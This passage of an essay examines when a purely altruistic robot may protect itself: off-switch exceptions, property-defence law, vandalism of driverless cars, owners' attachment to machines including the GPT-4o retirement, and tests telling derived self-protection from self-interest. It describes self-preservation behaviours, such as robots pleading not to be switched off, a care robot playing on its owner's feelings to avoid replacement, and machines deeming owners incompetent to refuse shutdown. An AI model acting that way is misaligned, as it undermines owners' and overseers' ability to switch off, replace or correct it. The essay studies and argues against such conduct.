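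Whether a decision can be undone also matters when the owner is drunk. If they want to switch the robot off, it should let them, because they can switch it on again in the morning. If they order it into a lake to amuse their friends, it should suggest waiting until morning and refuse if they insist, unless they said while sober that they would want it to go in. The robot should act on the owner's preferences, and drunken orders are unreliable evidence of them.

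Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for the self-driving car taking them to preschool alone, because the car's task is clear and the toddler couldn't recognize a fault or respond to it properly. They add that this clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. Milli and colleagues note that a car should let its owner take over if it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual mode by accident. A robot vacuum cleaner may as well let a child switch it off, because that isn't dangerous.

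These exceptions create a loophole. A machine that is allowed to ignore incompetent people has to decide who is incompetent, and it could treat the wish to scrap a working robot as proof, which would let it refuse any owner who wanted it scrapped. The machine should therefore judge competence on evidence other than the disputed order, such as the person's age or slurred speech, and refer the decision to another responsible person if it can.

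### Belonging to someone else

The idea that one should look after oneself for an owner's sake is much older than robots. In Plato's *Phaedo* (62b–c), Socrates, whom an Athenian court has sentenced to drink poison, tells his friend Cebes that people are possessions of the gods. Cebes would be angry if one of his own possessions killed itself without any sign that he wanted it dead. Socrates argues that people likewise shouldn't kill themselves until a god sends some necessity, like the one he now faces.

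John Locke makes a similar argument in section 6 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He says that people are God's workmanship and therefore God's property, so they may not destroy themselves or abandon their station when they choose. He adds that they may not destroy even a creature they own, except where "some nobler use than its bare preservation calls for it".

Part of Plato and Locke's argument about self-preservation fits a purely altruistic machine well, though the papers on the off-switch game don't draw this comparison. In that argument, the duty of self-preservation exists for the owner's sake and ends when the owner gives permission. Locke's exception would also allow the owner to send the robot into a fire for a good enough reason. However, both philosophers assume a wise owner, so they don't need to address what a possession should do when its owner is drunk.

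David Hume attacks the argument in "Of Suicide", published in 1777, after his death. If everything that happens is God's doing, he argues, a suicide is as much God's work as a death caused by a lion or a fever. And if it were wrong to shorten a life that God had meant to last longer, it would also be wrong to save one by stepping out of the way of a falling stone. His point is that nobody can single out some events as what the owner wants when the owner causes all of them. This objection has little force in the machine's case, because its owner can say what they want and doesn't cause everything that happens to it.

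Hume's other main objection is that people have interests of their own, so nobody has to accept great misery to do society a little good. A person can say this to any supposed owner, but a purely altruistic machine can't, because it has no interests to set against its owner's. Hume adds that people whose suffering has made them tired of life may take that as a sign that God has recalled them from their post. A worn-out robot can't treat its condition as permission to scrap itself. It should tell its owner what repairs would cost and ask whether to scrap it, because the owner may want to keep it anyway.

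## What a machine may do to people who damage it

A vandal has no right to decide that someone else's robot can be destroyed, so a purely altruistic machine still has reason to protect itself from the vandal. That doesn't settle how much it may hurt the vandal. If the machine protects itself only as someone's property, it seems that it may use no more force than its owner may use to defend a possession.

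### How far an owner may go

Under the Iowa Code's *Defense of property* (2015), a person may use reasonable force to prevent or stop criminal interference with their property. The section explicitly doesn't authorize leaving a spring gun or trap unattended for that purpose. A spring gun is a firearm that an intruder sets off by accident, for example by opening a door.

*Katko v. Briney* (1971) is a well-known American case on spring guns. After several thefts from an empty Iowa farmhouse, its owner, Briney, rigged a shotgun in a bedroom and aimed it at leg height. In 1967 it blew away much of the lower leg of Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars. A jury awarded Katko $30,000 in damages, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award.

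The court reasoned that human life and limb far outweigh an interest in property, according to Legal Dictionary's *Katko v. Briney*. An owner may use force that could kill or seriously injure an intruder only if the intruder threatens people with death or serious injury, and nobody was in the farmhouse. Because Briney could not lawfully have shot Katko in person to save the jars, he could not lawfully set up a gun to shoot him.

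Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, considers what the case implies for security robots. A spring gun can't tell a thief from a firefighter or warn anyone before it fires, whereas a good robot might do both. But these abilities don't answer the court's main objection, because Katko was a thief. The Iowa Code's sentence about traps covers only those left "unattended and unsupervised", so it might not apply to a robot whose operator is watching through its cameras. The operator would still have to use only reasonable force.

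A robot on its own should arguably be allowed to use less force than its owner. An owner guarding a television may use more force if a burglar attacks him, because a person is then in danger. If the burglar attacks a robot guarding the television, still only property is in danger.

### The clause that British researchers deleted

In *Principles of Robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) present five rules that they drafted in 2010 at a meeting organized by two UK research councils and published online in 2011. Under the third rule, robots are products, and designers should make them safe and secure. In the commentary, Boden and colleagues accept that owners may want to protect their robots, much as they fit alarms to houses and cars, but put human safety first.

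A draft of the Principles gave manufacturers or owners the right to build "self defence" capabilities into a robot, but the group deleted that phrase. Its commentary gives built-in taser shocks as an example of what owners might want against thieves and vandals, and concludes that a robot should never be "armed" to protect itself. Boden and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than existing law, under which the question would generally be whether the owner had committed a crime such as assault without reasonable excuse. A court might therefore excuse an owner whose robot gave a burglar a mild shock, but the Principles would still rule out building the device into the robot.

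The stricter rule seems right. A court judges force afterwards, when it knows who got hurt and why, but a designer has to choose the device in advance for everyone the robot might mistake for a thief, including toddlers and people with heart conditions.

The Principles are not law, although a British standard on robot ethics incorporates them. Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, observes that they are intended to fit into existing systems of law and ethics, which may need to develop. The ban on arming robots does not cover a driverless car, which carries no weapon but can easily crush someone.

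Boden and colleagues hold that a robot is never legally responsible for anything, so they address their rules to the people who design, sell and use robots. If a robot breaks a vandal's wrist, some person must be held responsible for the injury.

### Counting the vandal's injuries

A purely altruistic machine has a further reason for restraint because the vandal's preferences also count. Its designers might give malice no weight, so that the machine ignores the vandal's enjoyment of the damage, but an injury such as a broken wrist would still count as much for the vandal as for anyone else.

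Suppose a man is about to throw an $8,000 delivery robot off a bridge. If the robot could break free only by taking a 1% chance of seriously injuring him, the expected harm would be $14,910 using official US values for injuries, so the robot should let him throw it. If breaking free carried only a 10% chance of a minor injury, the expected harm would be $4,260, so the robot should break free. Both answers are close to what the law would probably allow the robot's owner to do.

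The calculation can permit more force than the law when the machine is very valuable. Losing the robot at the remote clinic could cost patients $1.46 million, so by the same calculation the robot could accept a 98% chance of seriously injuring a vandal. An owner who did that to save a machine would struggle to defend it as reasonable force. The principle that a machine may do no more than its owner may therefore doesn't follow from the loss to people alone.

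As with the child under the bookcase, the figures omit how people want robots to behave, and most people would hate to live among machines that injure people to protect equipment. The clinic robot may also have mistaken a technician for a vandal. It can usually do something gentler than breaking someone's leg, such as locking the door and calling the police, and when it can, the $1.46 million justifies only the gentler action.

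### Attacks in the street

People now regularly attack robots in public. SFist (2026) reports that people spray-painted and burned cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes attacks on delivery robots over the following year or so. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded and pounded one, and a man in Miami tried to throw another off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement, and the video drew nearly 2.5 million views.

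A robot in Los Angeles could do most things for itself but couldn't stand up without help. A passer-by found it face down and sent it on its way, then three hours later saw another man kicking it. The rescuer plainly minded seeing the robot damaged, as Russell expected some passers-by would, but the man kicking it plainly did not.

Some people obstruct robots without damaging them. Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, reports on Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old in Philadelphia who made a habit of standing in front of them. A blocked robot risks only delivering a meal late. If pushing past her carried even a 0.1% chance of a serious injury, the expected harm would be $1,491, so the robot should wait or go around. Her protest is also evidence that some people don't want robots on the pavement, and a machine serving everyone's preferences should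 take that into account.

One man in Denver has thrown eggs at Waymo's cars about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) reports that he first boxes the cars in with traffic cones, and that his own car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service.

### Responses ranked by the harm they risk

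Waymo's cars stop when someone is close by, and their exterior cameras record what happens. According to TechSpot, support agents can stay on the line with riders and work with the police, and riders can ask the car to pull over or change its destination. Waymo tells riders who feel threatened to call 911. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's regulator, lists newer features that let riders sound the horn or show on a screen that they urgently need help.

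The table lists these responses, and some more forceful ones, roughly from least to most dangerous, assuming nobody is inside the machine.

| Response | How it could hurt someone |
|---|---|
| Record the attack and call a person | Hardly at all, though recording intrudes on bystanders' privacy |
| Sound a horn or alarm | It could startle someone or anger the attacker |
| Stop and stay put | The machine could block an ambulance |
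| Leave along a clear path | The machine could hit someone its sensors missed |
| Push past a person | The machine could knock them down or run them over |
| Shock, spray or strike the attacker | The response itself can injure, and the attacker could fall into traffic |

Stopping is a better response than leaving because even small robots may hurt people when they move. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports a woman's allegation that a delivery robot repeatedly struck and injured her. The mall robot that headed for busier areas to avoid children also created some of this risk.

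The order of responses can depend on where the machine is. For example, it should avoid stopping on a railway line or sounding a horn beside a nervous horse. A machine with derived self-protection should compare the risks in each situation and start with the gentlest response that is likely to work.

### When someone is inside

A ban on using force to protect property gives little guidance when breaking the machine would also hurt a person. The problem is older than computers. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* reports that in 1829, millworkers who had lost their jobs threw stones at a steam carriage traveling from London to Bath and wounded the stoker.

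In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers, tried to lift the car, and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) reports that Waymo's support line refused to direct the car away while someone stood nearby. After about six minutes, bystanders cheering the attacker distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

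A worse attack followed on May 9. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), one man grabbed the bumper of a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson, and the car stayed still while he and another man smashed its windows. Remote support declined to move it. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson couldn't sound the horn, although Waymo had listed that feature in its January filing. The regulator describes it as a way for riders to find their car. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy.

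Suppose a passenger has a 5% chance of serious injury if the car stays put during such an attack, and backing away at walking pace has a 1% chance of moderately injuring one of the attackers. The expected harm is $74,550 if the car stays and $6,674 if it leaves, so it should leave. If the car were empty and staying would cost only $3,000 in broken windows, it should stay. The car's value hardly matters when there is a passenger, since the car should leave whenever the passenger's risk of serious injury is above about 0.45%.

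However, the car first has to recognize an attack. Someone banging on the window may be trying to warn of a child under the wheels. Suppose people stand close to cars for harmless reasons 1,000 times for every attack, and the software detects 99% of attacks but mistakes 1% of harmless encounters for attacks. The car would then back away from about ten harmless people for every attacker. If each of those moves also carried a 1% chance of a moderate injury, the false alarms would cost $66,740, almost cancelling the roughly $67,200 gained by escaping the real attack.

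This is a good reason for the car to stop by default, but it doesn't justify Waymo's refusal to move it. A support agent who is on the phone with a frightened rider and can see through the car's cameras can rule out most false alarms in seconds. Gazetteer SF quotes the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman, who says a human driver is "the captain of the ship" and asks who takes that role when a computer can only navigate traffic. A support agent could take that role if Waymo allowed agents to back the car slowly away from an attacker.

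Some riders were glad that the car did not move. Five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and gave up after about five minutes. The Star reports that he felt safe inside and thought a human driver might have panicked and made things worse. Amina Green felt like a "sitting duck" when two men blocked her car in 2024, but still preferred Waymo to a service with human drivers. Their experiences suggest that locked doors are often enough, though perhaps not against an attacker who has already broken the windscreen.

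What the car should do is less clear when it can escape only by seriously hurting people. Suppose two attackers are about to kill a passenger, and driving away would certainly kill both of them. If the car counts everyone equally, it should stay, because two deaths are worse than one. The law on defending people, however, could well allow a human driver to drive away. Protecting the passenger also seems fairer, since the attackers can end the danger by walking away. If most people prefer a rule that protects the passenger, a machine that serves human preferences has to count that preference too.

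The Autopian argues that the public, not companies, should decide such questions. Companies currently have a lot of discretion. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) restates the requirement that driverless taxi companies describe how they will respond to dangers such as "hostile individuals", but the requirement doesn't specify when a car should move.

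The same reasoning covers patients. If someone tries to smash a ventilator while a patient is breathing through it, a care robot that blocks the blow is defending the patient. It may use more force than the blood-testing robot could, because the patient could die within minutes, whereas the clinic has time to send its samples elsewhere.

### Whether restraint invites attacks

A machine that never fights back is safe to attack, and people soon learn this. The man in Denver relies on the cars being too cautious to move. On this view, a ban on resistance just shifts the harm from vandalism to owners and riders, and a machine that takes their losses into account should discourage attacks.

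A purely altruistic machine should count the attacks it could deter. Suppose a shock device would prevent 30 eggings that each cost $200 in cleaning and lost fares, saving $6,000. If each shock carried a 1% chance of a serious injury, one use would do $14,910 in expected harm, more than all the eggings together. The device would be worthwhile only if the threat alone deterred people, and somebody would surely test it. A dramatic reaction might even attract people like the curious children in the mall.

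The police can deter vandals even if the machine is unarmed. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reports an arrest after a bystander filmed a man attacking a car. Barmann notes that prosecutors in San Francisco charged another man with felony vandalism in 2025 after four incidents.

This reply depends on enforcement. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the Denver police aren't sure they can charge the man with a crime. After the attack on Watson, Waymo refused to give him the car's footage, and Barmann reports that the police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless the company wanted to press charges. An operator that withholds such footage gives up one of its safest deterrents. It could also defeat the cone trick at little risk by having an agent check that there are no roadworks and nobody in the way, then letting the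 car drive over the cones.

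## When people become attached to a particular machine

An owner who loses a robot can usually buy another, but some owners want the one they had. Attachment is a person's wish that a particular machine continue to exist, even if an equal substitute is available.

People who are attached to a particular machine lose something when it is destroyed, even if they never find out and so are never upset. Suppose a repair shop accidentally crushes a family's robot and quietly returns an identical one, with the same memories and the same scratches. A purely altruistic machine would count this as a loss to the family if they were attached to the original robot, but not if they only wanted one like it.

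When people are attached to a machine, replacing it has a further cost, A, which is what they would pay to keep this machine rather than accept the substitute. The loss to people becomes

L = min(R + m, P + n + A) + D

where D now covers only the distress they would feel either way. Suppose the household robot needs $9,000 of repairs, so that the replacement cap would normally hold the loss at $6,200. If keeping this robot is worth $4,000 to them, replacing it would cost them $10,200, so they do better to pay for the repair and six days of missed service, a total of $9,180. The price of a new robot no longer caps the loss. Only the strength of the family's attachment does.

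The machine should then take more care of itself. The family would lose $10,200 if it were destroyed, so the machine would accept certain destruction to protect the child under the bookcase only if the risk of the $200,000 injury exceeded 5.1%. Without attachment, the threshold was 3.1%.

A machine can learn about attachment from what people do. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner breaks under warranty. The maker offers to send a new one tomorrow, but the owner asks for the same one back and sweeps the floor by hand for two weeks. If the missed cleaning is worth $2 a day, the owner has given up $28 and the longer life of a new machine. This suggests attachment, but the owner may just want to keep the old machine's map of the flat, which took an afternoon to make. The owner is attached only if they would still refuse a new machine with the map already loaded.

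### Why a copy of an heirloom won't do

A woman would not swap her grandmother's ring for one in a jeweller's window, even if the two were indistinguishable. Philosophers have often used "intrinsic value" for both the value a thing has because of its own properties and the value it has for its own sake. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983, online 2012) separates these meanings. Langton (2007) explains that the proposal distinguishes whether a thing has value in itself or from another source and, separately, whether people value it as an end or as a means.

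In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) give examples of things that people value for their own sake because of a relation to something else, such as Napoleon's hat and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. A perfect copy of the dress would have the same cloth and stitching but not the same history. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that a wish to feel connected to Diana may explain why people came to cherish the dress, but it doesn't follow that they value it only as a means to that feeling.

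Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, notes that some philosophers deny that people value heirlooms for their own sake. But people seem to cherish an heirloom in a way that they don't cherish a digital photograph of the same relative, although both are reminders. A machine only needs to determine whether its owner would accept a copy, which doesn't require settling this dispute.

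In one of Tenen's examples, Candace is moving house and loses a ring that her partner's grandmother gave to her partner. She cares about the ring only because her partner does, but no other ring will put things right. The example also fits a purely altruistic machine, which would value its own body in the same way. It could treat itself as irreplaceable without valuing itself for its own sake.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also suggest a way to tell the two attitudes apart. Someone who looks after a thing for its own sake acts because of what the thing is. The granddaughter keeps the ring because it was her grandmother's, not because she happens to want it. The robot's only reason to stay intact is that its owner wants it to. If the owner stopped wanting this, the ten years the robot spent carrying the family's children to bed would no longer give it any reason to protect itself.

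The machine also has to find out what its owner's wish requires. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen ask whether people who value such a dress want it to go on existing or would mind only if someone deliberately destroyed it. An attached owner might want the robot to keep working, or might prefer to retire it to a shelf where it would be safe. Some owners would accept a new body loaded with last night's backup, while others would want the old body back. Loving something doesn't always mean wanting it to survive. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen quote the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who observes that someone who loves a gravely ill person may wish them a quick and merciful death.

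### Hesitating at the switch

Two laboratory experiments tested whether people are reluctant to switch off a robot they have just met. In the earlier one, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with an expressive face. The robot worked with the person, making either good or poor suggestions in either a polite or a pushy manner. The instructions had warned that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told the person to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the person turned the dial.

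All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. Those who had played with the clever, polite version took 34.5 seconds on average to do it, compared with 11.8 seconds for the version that was neither. But only eight people had played with the clever, polite version, and their times varied widely. Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results because the groups were small.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues gave people more freedom to refuse. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some participants, the robot joked and talked about itself, while with others it kept to the task. Then a voice over a loudspeaker told them they could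 switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

| | Left the robot on | Switched it off | Average hesitation before switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot objected | 13 | 30 | 10.0 seconds |
| Robot stayed silent | 1 | 41 | 4.7 seconds |

The objection made a large difference, but the participants had probably not become attached to the robot. If they had, the friendly version should have been harder to switch off, but friendliness had no significant effect on how many people left the robot on. Among those who switched off an objecting robot, people who had met the friendly version hesitated for 6.2 seconds, compared with 14.4 for those who had met the businesslike one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the businesslike robot's emotional plea clashed with the impression it had made earlier.

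The participants' reasons for leaving the robot on were mixed too. Some felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others left it on because they had the choice, were curious about what it would do next, or were afraid of doing something wrong. Only the first two reasons concern the robot's fate, and another robot of the same kind with the same script would presumably have aroused the same pity. Nobody in either experiment had to give up much to keep the robot on, so neither experiment shows how much they valued its survival.

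### Damage that is hard to watch

Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* quotes an account of a military test of a many-legged robot, built by the roboticist Mark Tilden, that cleared mines by setting them off. The robot lost a leg in each explosion and crawled on with the rest, which delighted Tilden. When it was dragging itself along on its last leg, the Army colonel in charge ordered a halt and called the test "inhumane".

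This is a single anecdote, and the colonel may not have been attached to that particular robot. Another of the same design would probably have upset him just as much. In the formula, his reaction belongs to D, the distress that damage causes, which could easily be reduced by giving the robot wheels or having it work where nobody has to watch.

Some soldiers seem to care about a particular robot. Macmillan (2010) describes a bomb-disposal robot in Iraq that soldiers had named Gordon. It was deployed in 2007, and a roadside bomb destroyed it within three months. Many such robots went home draped in American flags, with letters explaining how they were destroyed.

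The soldiers still sent Gordon to search for bombs. Their choice makes sense even if they would grieve for the robot, because attachment has to be very strong to outweigh a risk to a person. The $150,000 mine-clearing robot faced a 30% chance of destruction, while a person doing the same job would face an expected harm of $142,000. Keeping the robot back would be justified only if the soldiers' attachment to it were worth more than about $323,000.

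### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

People can become attached to software as well as to physical machines. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these customers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

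The reprieve lasted about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said later models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In a service with 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people. If the 0.1% is a share of all ChatGPT users, the total includes many who couldn't choose GPT-4o because they weren't paying.

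Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user had named the chatbot and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For this user, a new model in the same interface was a different individual. Others objected mainly to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people may exaggerate grief when they write for an audience.

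*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared 150 Japanese and English posts and classed 78% of the Japanese ones as showing emotional dependency or attachment, against 38% of the English ones. Both figures are higher than Lai's 27%, which shows how much such results depend on the sample and on the definition of attachment.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 23,000 of them gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it, and a post could count under two reasons. The first two columns give Wu's results. The last column gives an assessment of whether an equally capable and warm successor would resolve the complaint.

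| Reason | Share of posts that gave one | Would an equal successor do? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% | Often not |
| Style and quality of the replies | 30.6% | Yes |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% | No, if users had no say |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% | Yes |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% | It depends on the concern |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% | Only if the history carried over |

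A good part of the campaign therefore came from people who wanted an equal substitute, which is not attachment in the strict sense. Someone who finds GPT-5 cold and would happily switch to a warmer model doesn't think OpenAI has supplied one. OpenAI's improvements to later models could satisfy that user, but no substitute can provide what the user who lost Rui wants.

Of the users' posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o to be restored or maintained. Only 3.5% called for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, and 1.1% for compensation or similar redress. Attachment might explain why so few users asked for money, since money couldn't replace what they had lost, but they may instead have thought they had no chance of getting any.

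These percentages describe people who used a campaign's hashtag, so they can't show how common attachment is among ChatGPT's users. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts. Wu has so far checked its coding of reasons, on a sample of 200, but not its coding of demands.

Whether GPT-4o survived its retirement depends partly on what counts as GPT-4o. OpenAI says in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the retired models remain available to developers through its programming interface. But Wu reports that four days after the retirement, OpenAI also withdrew the version in that interface that matched the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version left dated from November 2024. With some technical effort, users could still reach a version of GPT-4o, but not the exact model they had been talking to in 2025.

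### Developers who keep old models

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts users' attachment to a model as a cost of retiring it. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists "costs to users who value specific models" alongside safety risks, lost research opportunities and, most speculatively, risks to the models' own welfare. The company has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that training produced) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

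Preserving a model's weights is cheap, but it gives attached users little for now, because they can't talk to a model in storage. Keeping a model available costs much more, and Anthropic says the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Anthropic still kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives as one reason that the model was "beloved by many users". Anthropic doesn't promise to do the same for other models, but it publishes *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, a page of advice for users who value a specific model "on a personal level".

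The formula suggests that a company should go further and keep an old model running when the model is worth more to the people attached to it than it costs everyone else. If 100,000 people would each pay $10 a month to keep it, for example, it is worth $12 million a year to them. A purely altruistic model facing retirement would want the company to know both the value and the cost, but it should still let the company decide.

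### Should attachment count in full?

Attachment to a machine can rest on a mistake. One participant in a study by Horstmann and colleagues left the robot on out of pity, because it had said it was scared. But the researchers had written that line, and an experimenter in another room had played it. Someone who wants to keep a machine only because they think it is frightened might change their mind once they learn that its words were scripted.

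Russell's account of preferences deals with many such cases, because it concerns what people would choose if they knew all the facts. A wish that depends on a misunderstanding is poor evidence of what they would choose. The machine should correct the misunderstanding if it can, and then see whether the person still has the wish. Some of the wishes behind #keep4o depended on the claim that the newer models had less empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim and concluded that empathy was not what had changed.

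People are often attached to things without being mistaken about them. The granddaughter knows that the ring feels nothing. An owner can know exactly how a robot works and still want to keep the one that taught their son to read. And people who are unsure whether a machine can feel aren't mistaken to prefer being careful with it.

People can also be attached to something that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and the company later presented GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. But one user in Lai's sample credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. GPT-4o may have harmed some people and helped others. A machine that serves human preferences has to consider how each person's life would go with and without it, and can't take their affection as proof that it does them good.

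Another objection is that people's wishes should count only when they concern their own lives. Suppose a million people who have seen a video of an $8,000 delivery robot would each pay $1 for it to survive, although none of them will ever meet it. If their wishes count, destroying the robot would cost people $1,008,000. The robot should then save itself rather than prevent an otherwise certain injury to a child, valued at $200,000, which is absurd.

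Ignoring every wish about things outside one's own life would be a drastic remedy. It would also exclude a dying owner's wish that their robot go to a good home, and a parent's wish that their grown-up children be happy after the parent has died. The absurd result has a simpler cause, which is that the sum includes what the million viewers feel about the robot but leaves out what they feel about the child. The robot should step in if the viewers would pay an average of more than 81 cents each for it to do so, and surely they would.

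The most serious objection is that one person's attachment to a machine can put other people at risk. An owner who pays $9,000 to repair an old robot harms nobody. But suppose a family's attachment to its robot is worth $50,000, so that losing the robot would cost $56,200. The robot would then accept certain destruction to protect a neighbour's child from the $200,000 injury only if the chance of that injury exceeded 28.1%. The child would face more risk because of the family's attachment. A rich family could impose more risk than a poor one unless the machine corrected for wealth, as Russell's provisional rule of equal treatment requires.

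A defender of Russell's principle can reply that it takes people's preferences as they are. If designers decided which affections deserved to count, they would be writing the machine's objective themselves, which Russell wants them to stop doing. Russell does ask whether machines should ignore malice, so the principle may allow some exceptions, but an owner who is attached to a machine wishes nobody harm.

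On balance, attachment should count in full, but only at the strength that people's behaviour supports. A family that would refuse to pay a $10,000 repair bill doesn't value its attachment at $50,000, even if it tells the robot it does. Everyone else's preferences should also count in full, including their dislike of a machine that lets a child get hurt because its owners are fond of it. At a 10% risk, the expected harm to the child is $20,000, so the robot should sacrifice itself if that dislike adds up to more than $36,200 across the neighbours and everyone else who minds, which seems likely when a child is at risk.

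### Needs that a maker invents

If attachment to a machine counts in full, someone can profit by creating it. Under rule four of the British Principles of Robotics, designers should not use the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit vulnerable users. Boden and colleagues accept that robot toys may comfort people who can't keep a pet. But they warn that once a user is attached, the manufacturer could unfairly cost the owner or their family more money by claiming that the robot has needs or desires.

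A company might sell a robot cat for $400 to a man in a care home, then send him messages saying that the cat will be in pain without a $15 monthly treatment. Over five years he would pay $900 for the treatment, more than twice the price of the cat. He wants to spare the cat pain, but it feels none, and he would probably keep his money if he knew that.

Boden and colleagues' remedy is to let a robot give the impression of real intelligence only if anyone who owns or deals with it can find out what it really is, perhaps by looking it up in a public register. They found this rule the hardest to word. A register may not help a confused or lonely owner who never thinks to check it.

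A purely altruistic cat would tell the man that it needs no treatment, unless its maker had also given it the false belief that it does. If its software recorded a missed treatment as damage, the cat would ask for the $15 itself, out of concern for its owner's wishes. A machine's request can be very persuasive, even to someone who hasn't known the machine long. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, one scripted plea raised the share of people who left the robot on from 2% to 30%, and it would presumably have worked just as well if the robot had chosen the words itself.

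## Whether derived self-protection can turn into self-interest

A robot cat might ask for a $15 treatment out of concern for its owner or for its own sake, and a single request can't reveal which. A cat that asks for its own sake would show functional self-interest, which means behaving as though its own continuation were an end in itself, whether or not it feels anything. The two kinds of cat behave differently only when people no longer want the machine kept going.

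### Four tests and a care robot

A hypothetical care robot helps Edith, who is 84 and lives alone. An equally good replacement would cost her $12,000 and take five days to arrive, and she would lose service worth $60 a day while she waited. She would also pay $700 to keep this robot rather than switch to the replacement. Destroying it would therefore cost her $13,000. Four questions can distinguish derived self-protection from self-interest.

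Self-protection derived from human preferences should stop when people no longer care what happens to the robot. Suppose Edith moves in with her daughter and nobody wants her robot any more, even for parts. If its self-protection came only from people's wishes, it would walk to the recycling lorry when she told it to, without avoiding puddles on the way. If it knew all this and still argued to be kept in the garage, something other than people's wishes would be motivating it.

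One test for self-interest is whether the robot is indifferent between itself and an equal substitute. Edith's $700 gives even a purely altruistic robot some reason to prefer itself, so the test needs a client who has met neither robot. Suppose her care agency has to scrap one of two robots of the same model before assigning the other to such a client. If the agency asks one of them which to scrap, a purely altruistic robot should name the one with more worn joints, and have no preference if they are equally worn.

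One test of whether a robot's self-protection has turned into self-interest is whether it protects itself more than people's preferences justify. The short way to the chemist carries a 1% chance of destroying the robot, which is worth $13,000 to people, so the expected loss is $130. The safe way keeps Edith waiting for her tablets. The robot should go the safe way if she would pay $20 to avoid the wait, but the short way if she would pay $200. A robot that still chose the safe way at $200 would be acting as though its survival were worth at least $20,000, which is at least $7,000 more than people's preferences justify.

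One test of whether self-protection has turned into self-interest is whether the robot tries to influence people's wish to keep it. If the agency offers Edith a newer model, the robot should tell her truthfully what each can do. It may mention that she would have to show the new one where she keeps her glasses, because she would want to know that. But if it is normally matter-of-fact and starts saying how much it would miss her during the week she has to decide, it is trying to change her wish. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, counting playing on a user's guilt and getting the user to argue against the shutdown as resisting shutdown, but not ordinary farewells or comforting the user.

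Russell's coffee robot is a harder case because it protects itself to complete a fixed task. It isn't serving people's current wishes, but it doesn't value survival for its own sake either.

| Situation | Derived self-protection | Fixed task | Functional self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People stop caring about the machine | Stops protecting itself | Continues until the task is done | Continues |
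| An equal substitute can take over | Indifferent, unless people are attached | Indifferent, if the substitute will finish the task | Prefers itself |
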